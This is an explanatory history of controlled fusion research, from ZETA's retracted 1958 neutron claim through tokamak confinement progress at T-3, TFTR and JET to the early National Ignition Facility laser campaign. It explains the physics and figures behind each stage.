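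The British built ZETA, the Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly, to use both methods. "Zero energy" meant nobody expected it to produce net power. Its aluminium ring was about 3 metres across, with a bore of 1 metre, and a 150-tonne transformer drove currents of up to 200,000 amperes through the gas. It was the largest fusion machine in the world, but it cost only about a million dollars.

ZETA started in August 1957, and its plasma lasted for milliseconds instead of microseconds. On 30 August, running on deuterium, it produced about a million neutrons per pulse. Deuterium nuclei emit neutrons when they fuse, so the team needed to know whether the plasma was hot enough to produce that many. They estimated its temperature from the light of impurity atoms. When atoms move towards or away from an observer, the wavelength of their light shifts, so random motion widens each spectral line. The widths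 suggested 1 to 5 million degrees. At the upper end of that range, fusion caused by heat alone would have produced roughly the observed number of neutrons.

In January 1958, Thonemann, Butt and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy*, without firmly claiming where the neutrons came from. At the press conference, Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, warned that instabilities could also accelerate nuclei and produce neutrons. When reporters pressed him, he said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. British newspapers announced that the country had made its own sun.

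The IAEA seems generous in calling Cockcroft's figure "a reasonable, honest estimate". Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, had already described the same problem at Harwell on 26 April 1956, in a lecture that ITER's *60 years ago* calls a watershed. Soviet pinches had emitted neutrons at temperatures too low for thermonuclear fusion. American visitors to ZETA, including Spitzer, at first thought its neutrons were probably thermonuclear. Spitzer then calculated that the machine could not have delivered enough energy to heat the plasma to 5 million degrees in the time available. Others estimated the temperature from the plasma's electrical resistance, which falls as the plasma gets hotter, and found perhaps a tenth of the temperature inferred from the neutrons.

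In February and March 1958, Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar as ZETA, showed that its neutrons came from nuclei accelerated by an electric field rather than from a uniformly hot plasma. In a uniformly hot plasma the nuclei collide from all sides, so the neutrons should have the same average energy in every direction. If an electric field has accelerated some nuclei into a beam, neutrons that fly forward along the beam carry extra energy. Rose measured the neutrons with a cloud chamber, in which charged particles knocked loose by neutrons leave visible tracks, and found that their energy did depend on direction. When he had the operators reverse ZETA's current, the direction of higher energy reversed too.

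In May Harwell withdrew the claim. Time reported that fast atoms had struck slow ones, which specialists do not count as thermonuclear fusion. The deuterium nuclei had fused, much as they had in Rutherford's 1934 accelerator experiment, but a beam of fast atoms is no more useful for a power station than an accelerator is.

Wurzel and Hsu give the temperature of ZETA's nuclei as 0.09 keV, or about 1 million degrees. At that temperature, the standard formula for deuterium gives a fusion rate several million times lower than at 5 million degrees, so heat alone would have produced less than one neutron per pulse. The energy confinement time was 0.1 milliseconds, and the triple product was 9 × 10¹⁴ keV seconds per cubic metre, about 500,000 times too low for a gain of 1 with D-T fuel.

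A much larger successor, ZETA II, was meant to reach 100 million degrees and produce net power. The British authorities cancelled it in February 1959. They began a more modest machine, but William Penney, the new head of the Atomic Energy Authority, stopped it in August 1960 after learning that its design assumed a plasma without resistance.

### Forecasts after the retraction

In September 1958, at a second conference in Geneva, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disclosed their fusion research. They had secretly built similar machines and met similar problems.

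Thonemann now thought that physicists would need ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to learn whether it would be worth the cost. Cockcroft agreed. Edward Teller doubted that fusion power would be economical before the end of the century, because radiation would damage the reactor's materials. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that Bhabha kept to his date of 1975. Teller's forecast proved the most accurate, and he based it on engineering difficulties that would remain even if the plasma were stable.

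In a later article, the IAEA defended Bhabha's forecast as true "in some sense", because tokamaks had confined a plasma at 1 keV within twenty years. But Bhabha had predicted useful electricity, and a plasma at 1 keV is far too cool to produce it.

Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the conference as a young man, told the IAEA in an interview that journalists would not accept "we don't know", so scientists said "20 years or more" because nobody could predict that far ahead. He thought it might have been a mistake to give dates at all.

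Later work did confirm one of the neutron claims made at Geneva. Tuck had reported probable thermonuclear reactions in Scylla, a Los Alamos machine that compressed plasma with a current in a coil around the tube. Hintz's laboratory reached 10 keV with the same method in 1971, but then abandoned it because a machine large enough for a reactor looked unrealistic.

### Bohm diffusion

Spitzer's stellarators did not need a large current in the plasma, so they avoided the main cause of the kink, but they still lost their plasma. According to the IAEA, Hannes Alfvén, who chaired the Geneva session on diffusion, compared the problem to locking the door and finding the plasma going out of the window.

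In the simplest theory, a particle circles a field line and moves to a neighbouring one only when it collides with another particle. This classical diffusion falls with the square of the field strength, and it also falls as the plasma gets hotter, because fast particles collide less effectively. But during wartime work on uranium separation, the American physicist David Bohm had found a much faster loss in magnetised electric arcs. His formula for the diffusion coefficient was

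*D* = *kT* / 16*eB*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *e* the charge of an electron. With temperature in electronvolts and the field in tesla, *D* is simply *T*/16*B* square metres per second. The factor of 16 was an empirical estimate, not a result derived from theory. A cylinder of plasma with radius *a* empties in a time of about

τ = *a*² / 5.8*D*

Princeton's Model C, the largest of the early stellarators, had a plasma radius of about 5 centimetres and a magnetic field of about 3.5 tesla. At 0.2 keV, these formulas give a confinement time of roughly 0.1 milliseconds, the same value that Wurzel and Hsu list for the machine.

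Bohm diffusion would have been ruinous for a reactor. For a plasma at 14 keV, 2 metres in radius, in a field of 5 tesla, the diffusion coefficient is 14,000/(16 × 5) = 175 square metres per second, more than a million times the classical value. The plasma would escape in about 4 milliseconds. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, ignition requires an energy confinement time of about 2 seconds, some 500 times longer. Confinement time grows with the square of the radius, so the plasma would have to be about 46 metres in radius. Otherwise, the field would have to be some 2,700 tesla. Heating the plasma also increased the loss, because Bohm diffusion rises with temperature.

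Nobody in the early 1960s knew whether this loss was a law of nature or a fault of particular machines. Braams (1974) points out in *Status of Thermonuclear Research* that in every magnetic machine, a hot plasma held away from a cool wall must have gradients of pressure, density and temperature. These gradients can supply energy to small waves, which carry particles and heat across the field. In 1968, results from T-3, a Soviet tokamak, showed that a plasma could be confined much better than Bohm's formula predicted.

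### Missing theory and missing measurement

The false claim for ZETA resulted mainly from a failure of measurement. The instrument Rose used to disprove it was in the same building, and his test took only weeks. If Harwell had run that test in the autumn of 1957, it would have avoided the embarrassment, but the plasma would still have leaked just as fast.

Gaps in theory were more to blame for the poor confinement. Physicists could calculate the sausage and kink instabilities by hand, and their remedies did lengthen the life of the plasma. But the calculations covered only the large, fast motions of a perfect conductor. They left out resistance and the small-scale turbulence that caused losses in ZETA and the stellarators. These omissions were hard to notice until a machine was stable enough to reveal the next kind of loss.

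Better instruments would also have helped. Turbulence widens spectral lines as heat does, so the early temperature measurements, which relied on line width, could not distinguish a hot plasma from a turbulent one. A laser beam gives a much more direct measurement of the electrons' temperature, because the electrons scatter the light and their motion spreads its wavelength, but Theodore Maiman did not build the first laser until 1960. ZETA's physicists spent much of the following decade developing the technique on their discredited machine, which ran until 1968.

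## The tokamak from T-3 to JET: thirty years of gains in confinement

### How a tokamak holds its plasma

The tokamak combines the pinch's plasma current with a strong magnetic field from external coils. According to ITER's *August 1968*, the Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm suggested this arrangement as early as 1951. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow began building tokamaks in the mid-1950s.

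Coils around a ring-shaped chamber make a magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring. This field alone cannot hold a plasma, because of the drift that Spitzer's figure of eight was meant to cancel. Nuclei drift upward and electrons downward, or the reverse, and the separated charges set up an electric field that pushes the plasma outward into the wall. To prevent this, a transformer drives a current through the plasma, which adds a second field that circles the plasma the short way round. The combined field lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole. A particle following one of these lines passes through the upper and lower halves of the plasma in turn. An upward drift carries it away from the centre in the upper half and back towards the centre in the lower half, so the drift cancels.

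The current could also cause the kink that threw pinches against their walls. Whether it does depends on the safety factor, *q*, which is the number of times a field line goes the long way round the ring while it winds once the short way. For a thin ring of radius *R*, containing a plasma of radius *a* that carries a current *I* in a coil field *B*,

*q* = 2π*a*²*B* / μ₀*RI*

A kink grows only if it is longer than the distance over which a field line winds once around the plasma. A shorter kink has to bend the strong field lines, which takes more energy than the current's own field releases. In a ring, no kink can be longer than the circumference. If *q* is above 1, a field line travels more than the circumference before it completes a turn, so a kink long enough to grow does not fit. This condition is the Kruskal-Shafranov limit. Mirnov's *V.D. Shafranov, in the Years of Tokamak Formation*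 calls it a fundamental limit on the plasma current. More complicated kinks appear when *q* at the plasma's edge falls to about 2, so operators usually keep it near 3 or higher.

T-3, the third tokamak at the Kurchatov Institute, had a ring radius of 1 metre and a plasma radius of about 15 centimetres. Wurzel and Hsu list its field as 2.5 tesla and its current as 85,000 amperes, which give a *q* of 3.3. In ZETA, *q* was about 0.1 because the coil field was weak and the current large.

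To keep its plasma stable, a tokamak uses a magnetic field whose pressure far exceeds the plasma's. T-3's field exerted about 25 atmospheres to hold a plasma at about a twentieth of an atmosphere, even at the centre. A tokamak therefore needs large, expensive magnets for a modest amount of plasma, while a pinch uses its field far more efficiently for as long as it lasts.

### Doubts about T-3, and a British thermometer

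At a conference near Novosibirsk in August 1968, Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, announced that electrons in T-3 and a smaller tokamak had exceeded 10 million degrees. He said the plasma had stayed that hot for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's stellarator had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond.

Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that this was impossible and that he must have measured runaway electrons. Faster electrons are slowed less often by collisions in a plasma, so an electric field can accelerate a few of them to very high energies. Those few can make a cool plasma appear hot on an instrument that responds to the total energy. Gottlieb suggested putting a wire into the plasma to stop the runaways and watching the apparent temperature fall. Valery Chuyanov, who worked at the Kurchatov Institute, told ITER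 that the team had announced lower figures than it had measured. After ZETA, though, outsiders had good reason to ask for a better measurement.

Artsimovich invited the British to measure T-3's electron temperature. The fusion laboratory at Culham had spent about five years developing laser scattering, which ZETA's physicists had worked on. The electrons' motion spreads the scattered light of a ruby laser over about 100 nanometres in a plasma at 1 keV and about 30 nanometres at 0.1 keV. Runaway electrons are too few to affect that width noticeably. But the scattered light is hard to detect because, at T-3's density, each centimetre of the beam's path scatters only about one photon in 75 billion.

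Four physicists and a technician took 5 tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. They opened the tokamak's ring to fit windows and mounted the laser to protect it from vibration. By early August they had fired it into 88 plasmas. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), their paper in *Nature*, reported temperatures from 0.1 to 1 keV, which agreed with those from other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible.

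The result ruled out Gottlieb's explanation, but it applied only to the electrons. Fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei, which Wurzel and Hsu put at 0.3 keV, against 1.05 keV for the electrons. They give an energy confinement time of 3 milliseconds. Artsimovich's figure of 10 to 20 milliseconds is longer because it was the time the plasma stayed hot. Even 3 milliseconds was about twenty times as long as Bohm's formula allows for a plasma of that size, field and electron temperature, so Bohm diffusion was a fault of particular machines rather than a law of nature.

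Princeton immediately decided to convert its Model C stellarator into a tokamak, which matched T-3's results six months later. Laboratories elsewhere in the United States and in France, Japan and Germany also took up the design. The doubts had delayed the field by about a year. *Mission to Moscow*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, describes laser scattering as still a key measurement on tokamaks.

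### Heat that leaked faster than collisions could carry it

A tokamak's current heats the plasma well at first, but the plasma's resistance falls as it gets hotter. The resistance at 10 keV is about a thirtieth of that at 1 keV, so the current alone cannot bring a normal tokamak to fusion temperatures. Engineers therefore added beams of fast deuterium atoms. The atoms carry no charge, so they cross the magnetic field freely. Inside the plasma they lose their electrons, become trapped by the field and heat the plasma through collisions. Radio waves can also supply heat.

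The nuclei reached several keV in the late 1970s, but heat was escaping much faster than collisions could explain. In a field of 5 tesla, a deuterium nucleus at 10 keV circles a field line at a radius of about 3 millimetres. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, collisions turn it aside about every 17 milliseconds, and each time it moves sideways by about that radius. The rate at which heat spreads is roughly the square of the step divided by the time between steps:

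(0.003 metres)² ÷ 0.017 seconds ≈ 0.0005 square metres per second

Soviet theorists showed in the late 1960s that particles take longer steps across the magnetic field in a ring-shaped plasma, because some of them bounce back and forth on the ring's outer side. These longer steps can raise the predicted heat loss about fiftyfold. In experiments, however, heat spread at about 1 square metre per second, tens of times faster than even the corrected theory predicted.

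Turbulence caused the heat loss. Small waves draw energy from gradients in the plasma and grow into eddies about a centimetre across, which exchange hot plasma for cold in about a ten-thousandth of a second. A step of 1 centimetre in that time gives a diffusivity of about 1 square metre per second, which matches the observed value.

That was a serious loss, but less than a hundredth of the Bohm value for a reactor. A plasma 2 metres in radius would keep its heat for about 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 milliseconds by Bohm's formula. Ignition at that density needs about 2 seconds, a gap designers could hope to close by building larger machines.

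They could not calculate how much larger, even though they knew the laws governing the particles. A calculation from those laws has to cover electron orbits a twentieth of a millimetre across and a plasma several metres wide. It also has to account for how the eddies interact with one another and flatten the temperature gradient that drives them. In 1982 Edward Frieman and Liu Chen published equations that average out the particles' rapid circling and keep the slower turbulence. Even with that simplification, computers could not model the turbulence of a realistic plasma in three dimensions until well into the 1990s. By then, TFTR in Princeton and JET in England, the largest tokamaks of their time, were already running.

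### A formula fitted to many machines

Without a theory, designers relied on measurements. On any one tokamak they could vary the current, field, density and heating power and measure how the confinement time changed. But they could not change the machine's size, so they had to compare tokamaks of different sizes. They assumed that confinement time is a product of powers of these quantities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so they could find the exponents by fitting a linear equation to the logarithms of the data.

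The version most often used for ITER, called IPB98(y,2), dates from 1998 and combines measurements from about a dozen tokamaks:

τE = 0.0562 × *I*^0.93 × *B*^0.15 × *n*^0.41 × *M*^0.19 × *R*^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78 / *P*^0.69

Here *I* is the current in millions of amperes, *B* the field in tesla, *n* the density in units of 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre, *M* the average mass of the fuel nuclei in proton masses, *R* the ring's radius in metres and *P* the heating power in megawatts. The factor ε is the plasma's radius divided by the ring's, and κ is the plasma's height divided by its width.

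Because the exponent for power is negative, doubling the heating cuts the confinement time by 38 per cent. Stored energy is heating power times confinement time, so it rises by only 24 per cent, and doubling it by heating alone takes more than nine times the power. The designers of TFTR and JET did not know this when they fixed the size of their machines in the 1970s, because the plasma current supplied most of the heat in the tokamaks of the time.

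Size has the opposite effect. Doubling every dimension while keeping the field and *q* the same lets the plasma carry twice the current. At the same density and temperature, the formula then gives a confinement time 6.4 times as long, so the plasma needs only a quarter more heating for eight times the volume. This is why each generation of tokamaks was larger than the last. T-3's plasma filled less than half a cubic metre, and JET's filled about 80.

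Confinement time depends only weakly on the magnetic field itself, but a stronger field permits a larger current at the same *q*, so doubling both slightly more than doubles the confinement time.

The formula describes how confinement varied in past machines without explaining why, so it may fail outside their range. For ITER's planned values, including a current of 15 million amperes, a magnetic field of 5.3 tesla, a ring radius of 6.2 metres and 87 megawatts of heating, it gives a confinement time of 3.6 seconds. The 3.7 seconds that Wurzel and Hsu list for ITER is thus an extrapolation from smaller tokamaks. It is more than four times the best confinement time in their JET data, 0.8 seconds in 1991.

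### The high-confinement mode

The formula describes plasmas in a state that physicists discovered by accident. In 1982 Fritz Wagner was studying beam heating in ASDEX, a tokamak in Garching, Germany. Extra heating normally made confinement worse, but in some of his plasmas the density and stored energy suddenly rose once the beam power passed a certain level. The light from gas at the edge dimmed because fewer particles were leaking out, and the confinement time roughly doubled.

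Other tokamaks soon reproduced this high-confinement mode, or H-mode. Turbulence dies down in a layer a few centimetres thick at the edge of the plasma, because neighbouring parts of the layer flow at different speeds and pull the eddies apart before they can carry much heat. Temperature and density rise steeply inward across the layer, which raises them throughout the interior.

ASDEX's divertor helped it reach H-mode. Extra coils led the outermost field lines away from the plasma to plates in a separate part of the chamber. The builders intended this to keep wall atoms out of the plasma, and they had no theory that predicted better confinement. Designers still estimate the heating power needed to enter H-mode from another formula fitted to experiments.

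According to the scaling formula, doubling the confinement time through size alone would require a tokamak about 30 per cent larger in every direction, with more than twice the volume. Wagner's discovery doubled the confinement time in existing machines without any construction, and nearly every later tokamak design has relied on it.

### Disruptions, tearing modes and edge bursts

Better confinement let the plasma hold more energy, which a tokamak can lose suddenly in a disruption. The plasma loses most of its heat in about a millisecond and its current within tens of milliseconds. The heat can melt the surfaces it strikes. The collapsing current induces currents in the metal chamber, and the magnetic field exerts forces on them that reached several hundred tonnes in JET. The collapse can also accelerate a beam of runaway electrons, which can burn a hole in the wall.

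A disruption can start when an operator raises the density, pressure or current too far, or when a flake of wall material falls into the plasma. Disruptions do more damage in large machines because stored energy grows with the plasma's volume, which increases faster than the area of the wall. JET's plasma held about 10 megajoules, and ITER's would hold about 350, the energy of some 80 kilograms of TNT. Operators usually limit the damage by firing frozen pellets into a failing plasma so that it radiates its energy evenly over the wall. Machine-learned controllers may help avoid some disruptions.

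Tearing modes, which are resistive instabilities that Furth, Killeen and Rosenbluth described in 1963, often precede a disruption. Where *q* equals a simple fraction such as 3/2 or a small whole number such as 2, a field line closes on itself after a few circuits, so a small disturbance there affects the same lines repeatedly. Resistance lets the lines break and rejoin into closed loops called magnetic islands. Heat flows quickly along the loops from one side of an island to the other, so the plasma loses its insulation across the island's width. In a hot plasma, pressure gradients drive part of the current. An island flattens the pressure inside it, which removes that current and makes the island grow. If a large island stops rotating with the plasma, a disruption often follows. Operators can shrink islands by aiming microwaves at them to replace the missing current.

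The edge bursts come from H-mode itself. Pressure builds up behind the insulating layer until the edge becomes unstable and throws out several per cent of the plasma's stored energy in less than a millisecond. Then the layer re-forms and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The bursts usefully flush out impurities, and existing tokamaks can withstand them. But in ITER a large burst could release about 20 megajoules, and the divertor plates can withstand repeated bursts only if each releases less than 1. Operators can suppress the bursts by slightly distorting the magnetic field at the edge, or trigger smaller ones with pellets.

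None of these instabilities makes a tokamak impossible, and theory explains each of them at least in outline, but they limit the conditions in which a tokamak can operate. After a disruption in an experiment, the staff can inspect the chamber and try again. A power plant would have to stay below several limits at once, for months at a time, while producing as much fusion as possible.

### TFTR and JET burn deuterium and tritium

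Most tokamaks use deuterium alone, because tritium is radioactive and the neutrons from D-T fusion make the machine radioactive too. Only TFTR and JET have produced large amounts of D-T fusion power. JET began its D-T experiments in November 1991 with a small proportion of tritium in its fuel. The table gives the gains that Wurzel and Hsu calculate from the actual fusion power and the heating power that entered the chamber.

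| Experiment | Heating (megawatts) | Fusion (megawatts) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, November 1991 | 14 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| TFTR, May 1994 | 34 | 9.3 | 0.28 |
| TFTR, November 1994 | 40 | 11 | 0.27 |
| JET, October 1997 | 26 | 16 | 0.63 |
| JET, December 2021 | 31 | 10 | 0.33 |
| JET, October 2023 | 35 | 13 | 0.37 |

TFTR's designers aimed for a gain of about 1 but fell short by a factor of nearly four, mainly because strong heating worsened confinement. JET's 1997 result remains the highest gain in any tokamak, but the plasma stayed near that gain for less than a second.

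In 2021 and 2023 JET set records for total fusion energy, 59 and 69 megajoules, in pulses that ran for about five seconds at lower gain. The second record is about the energy in two litres of petrol. Wurzel and Hsu note that the campaigns were meant to demonstrate long pulses and rehearse ITER's operation, not to set a record for gain. Between 2009 and 2011 engineers had also replaced JET's carbon wall, which absorbed tritium, with one of beryllium and tungsten. The new wall made confinement harder to achieve but was closer to what a reactor needs.

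Some of the fusion came from fast beam nuclei striking slower ones, the process that had misled ZETA's physicists. It supplied a large part of the output in TFTR and in JET's record pulse of 2021. This time physicists recognised the process, and the surrounding plasma was also hot enough to fuse. But beam fusion will contribute less in a larger, denser plasma, so these gains do not carry over directly to a reactor. JET's fusion power was also only a few per cent of the electrical power it used, since its copper magnets and heating systems drew several hundred megawatts during a pulse.

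### Nearly a millionfold, and then a halt

The triple product summarises the whole period. All values below are from Wurzel and Hsu, and the temperatures and densities are those of the nuclei at the centre of the plasma.

| Machine | Year | Temperature (keV) | Density (per cubic metre) | Energy confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.09 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
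| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| TFR (France) | 1974 | 0.95 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator A (MIT) | 1978 | 0.8 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C (MIT) | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1991 | 18.6 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose about 880,000-fold from ZETA to TFTR. Between T-3 and TFTR it doubled every 20 months on average, but most of that growth came early, with a 6,000-fold increase in the fifteen years to 1984 and less than a sevenfold increase in the next eleven.

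The laboratories defined confinement time differently, so their figures should be compared with care. Suppose a plasma storing 10 megajoules receives 20 megawatts, of which 5 are still raising its temperature. JET's physicists would subtract those 5 and report 10/15, or 0.67 seconds, while TFTR's would divide by the full 20 and report 0.5 seconds. Where the difference matters, Wurzel and Hsu convert the figures to TFTR's definition so that a gain of 1 means the same thing for every machine.

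TFTR's record also overstates the machine's performance. The plasma that set it, in February 1995, had a gain of only 0.16, while JET's best plasma of 1997 had a higher gain with a lower triple product, 4.7 × 10²⁰. The nuclei in TFTR were at 43 keV, above the range in which the triple product is a good guide to gain. At that temperature, fusion reactivity no longer rises fast enough to make up for the extra heat the plasma needs.

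No tokamak has beaten that triple product in the three decades since. Progress slows in every type of fusion machine as it approaches a gain of 1, and Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly blame the cost of the facilities. The scaling formula supports that explanation for tokamaks. ITER's projected triple product is about nine times TFTR's. At the same field, density and temperature, the formula requires a machine about 2.3 times as large in every dimension, with twelve times the volume. This estimate is rough because the formula describes a different type of plasma from TFTR's, but ITER's ring radius is in fact about 2.5 times TFTR's.

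JET's design team assembled in 1973, but the machine did not produce its first plasma until 1983 or its best D-T result until 1997, the year TFTR closed. The smaller tokamaks that followed could study turbulence, edge bursts and wall materials, but most had no prospect of setting a record. The first tokamak with a larger plasma than JET's, Japan's JT-60SA, started up in 2023 and does not use tritium.

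MIT's small, strong-field tokamaks were the exception to the rule that larger machines performed better. Alcator C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation, 30 September 2016, and the record still stands, according to Shankland (2026) in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*. The article comes from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has an interest in the approach because it is building the strong-field tokamak SPARC. But Wurzel and Hsu's figures also show the benefit of a strong field. C-Mod reached almost a tenth of TFTR's triple product with a plasma of about 1 cubic metre, compared with nearly 40 in TFTR. C-Mod's copper magnets had to be chilled with liquid nitrogen and could run for only a few seconds before they overheated.

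## The National Ignition Facility: ignition in 2022 and what it left undone

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the first machine to reach a scientific gain of 1. No tokamak has done so. Livermore's physicists had hoped to reach that gain ten years earlier, but in their first campaign the fuel released about a four-hundredth of the energy they had designed for.

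### From laser pulse to fusion burn

NIF uses indirect drive, in which X-rays rather than laser light strike the fuel capsule. Its 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long through holes in both ends and hit the inner wall. The wall heats to about 3 million degrees and fills the cylinder with X-rays, which reach the capsule from all sides more evenly than separate beams could.

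The capsule is a hollow diamond ball about 2 millimetres across. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium lines the inside, and D-T vapour fills the centre. The X-rays boil off the outer surface of the diamond, and the escaping material pushes the rest inward, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The shell reaches nearly 400 kilometres a second. The laser pulse lasts less than a hundred-millionth of a second. It grows stronger in steps, and each step sends a shock wave through the shell. Several well-timed shocks heat the fuel less than one strong shock would, and cooler fuel is easier to compress.

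When the shell converges on the centre, its motion turns into heat and creates the hot spot, where fusion begins. Helium nuclei from the first reactions further heat the hot spot and also heat the inner edge of the surrounding cold fuel, which then joins the hot spot and burns. The burn spreads outward until the pressure blows the fuel apart, about a ten-billionth of a second later.

Most of the energy is lost before it reaches the fuel. Andrea Kritcher, a designer of the successful Livermore implosions, gives the amounts at each stage. The capacitors that power the laser store more than 300 megajoules (MJ), and this energy produces about 2 MJ of laser light. The capsule absorbs 150 to 250 kilojoules of that, and the fuel receives only 10 to 15 kilojoules as energy of motion. To match the laser's 2 MJ, the fuel has to release 130 to 200 times the energy it receives.

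### Why the fuel must be compressed

The fraction of the fuel that burns before it flies apart depends on its density ρ multiplied by its radius *R*. A standard approximation for hot D-T fuel is

fraction burned = ρ*R* / (ρ*R* + 6)

with ρ*R* in grams per square centimetre. To burn a third of the fuel, ρ*R* must be 3. The mass of a ball with a given ρ*R* is

*M* = (4π/3) × (ρ*R*)³ / ρ²

Frozen D-T has a density of about 0.25 grams per cubic centimetre, so without compression the ball would weigh 1.8 kilograms. Burning a third of it would release as much energy as 49,000 tonnes of TNT. The mass needed falls with the square of the density, so compressing the fuel a thousandfold reduces that mass a millionfold, to 1.8 milligrams. Burning a third of that would release about 200 MJ, which a strong steel chamber could contain.

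John Nuckolls and three Livermore colleagues published this idea in *Nature* in 1972. They calculated that lasers could compress hydrogen to 10,000 times its liquid density, and that about 1 kilojoule of laser light might then be enough to release an equal amount of fusion energy. NIF eventually needed about 2,000 times as much light.

### How the estimate rose

Early calculations assumed that the capsule would absorb the light efficiently and stay nearly round as it collapsed. Shiva, a Livermore laser completed in 1977, delivered about 10 kilojoules of infrared light. The light accelerated some electrons to high energies, and these heated the fuel before it could be compressed. Livermore's next laser, Nova, reduced this problem by converting its light to ultraviolet. Nova delivered tens of kilojoules from 1984. Some of its planners had hoped it would ignite a capsule, but it did not come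 close to doing so.

Two other changes raised the energy requirement. Indirect drive pushes the capsule more evenly, but only about a tenth of the laser energy reaches it. Designers also found that very thin shells, which can move fastest, break up before they reach the centre. Thicker shells move more slowly and need more energy to ignite. In a formula that Livermore fitted to its simulations, the energy needed varies roughly with the inverse sixth power of the implosion speed, so an implosion 10 per cent slower needs nearly twice the energy.

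By the late 1980s American officials were considering a laboratory driver of up to 10 MJ. In 1990 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a smaller glass laser of 1 to 2 MJ, and Livermore designed NIF for 1.8 MJ. According to *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (2025), ignition ultimately required about twice the laser energy that physicists had projected before NIF was built.

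### Halite-Centurion

The decision to build NIF also drew on Halite-Centurion, a secret programme in which Livermore and Los Alamos exposed fusion capsules to X-rays from underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. The government has not released the details but has said that the tests settled basic doubts about whether such capsules could release much more energy than they absorb. Newspapers reported in 1988 that some of the capsules had ignited.

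If Halite-Centurion did ignite a small capsule of the general kind that NIF uses, it was a closer existence proof for laser fusion than either the Sun or the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear explosion can supply far more X-ray energy than any laser, and igniting a capsule with plenty of energy to spare does not show how little would be enough. Laser designers had to estimate that minimum from simulations and from Nova's much smaller implosions.

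### The campaign of 2009 to 2012

NIF opened in 2009 after construction that cost about $3.5 billion, and its managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Four months before that date, the progress report *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012) called ignition a "physics and technology grand challenge" and said the campaign was moving forward rapidly.

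Designers expected the implosions to release more than 1,000 kilojoules. The actual yield was about 2.5 kilojoules, according to Hurricane (2024), chief scientist of Livermore's laser-fusion programme. In December 2012 the government told Congress that it was too early to say whether NIF could ignite a capsule.

The campaign was a demanding test of simulation. The laser worked largely as intended, and the designers had some of the world's most powerful computers and decades of data from weapons tests and smaller lasers. They had also allowed for rough capsules and uneven beams. But their calculations omitted or could not resolve some defects, and oversimplified how the laser interacted with the plasma. Physicists already knew most of the mechanisms that spoiled the implosions, but not how large their effects would be or how they would combine.

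### What spoiled the implosions

The most important was an instability that Lord Rayleigh and Geoffrey Taylor had described long before anyone built a laser. When a light fluid supports a heavy one, any ripple at the boundary grows, and the heavy fluid sinks through in fingers. The same happens when hot, thin plasma pushes on a dense shell. Hurricane gives the approximate growth rate of a ripple at the capsule's outer surface as

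γ ≈ √(*kg* / (1 + *kL*)) − *kv*

Here *g* is the shell's acceleration and *k* is 2π divided by the ripple's wavelength. *L* is the distance over which the density changes at the surface, and *v* is the speed at which the X-rays wear away the shell. A gradual change in density slows the ripples' growth, and boiling material off the surface removes part of each ripple.

Without those two effects, a ripple of wavelength λ would grow by a factor of e^√(4π*d*/λ) while the shell accelerated steadily over a distance *d*. For a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres and a distance of 0.7 millimetres, the factor is about 12,000. A bump 10 nanometres high would grow to 0.12 millimetres, more than the thickness of the diamond shells NIF now uses. The two effects greatly reduce this growth, but they did not reduce it enough in the 2012 design, which used plastic capsules. Rosen (2014) reports that when the team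 pushed these capsules to higher speeds, plastic mixed into the hot spot and severely reduced its performance. The carbon in plastic radiates much more strongly than hydrogen, so even a little of it cools the fuel.

One large disturbance came from the two plastic membranes, each tens of nanometres thick, that hold the capsule in the middle of the cylinder. Later X-ray images showed that the membranes scarred the imploding shell where they lifted away from its surface, and the instability deepened the scars. Designers had expected such thin membranes to have little effect. The narrow tube used to fill the capsule also sent a jet of material into the hot spot.

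The implosions were also lopsided. The 2012 capsules were about 1.1 millimetres in radius and were meant to create a hot spot about 0.03 millimetres in radius. If one side of the shell moves 1 per cent faster than the other, it gets about 0.01 millimetres ahead, a third of the hot spot's radius. The collapsing shell then squeezes the fuel into a pancake or sausage shape, and part of the shell's motion never turns into heat.

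Interactions between the laser beams and the gas in the cylinder made symmetry harder to control. The gas was meant to keep the wall from expanding into the path of the beams, but the beams created waves in the gas plasma that scattered light back out or from one beam into another. Rosen puts the loss at more than 16 per cent of the laser energy. The interactions also produced fast electrons that could heat the fuel too early, as Shiva's infrared light had done.

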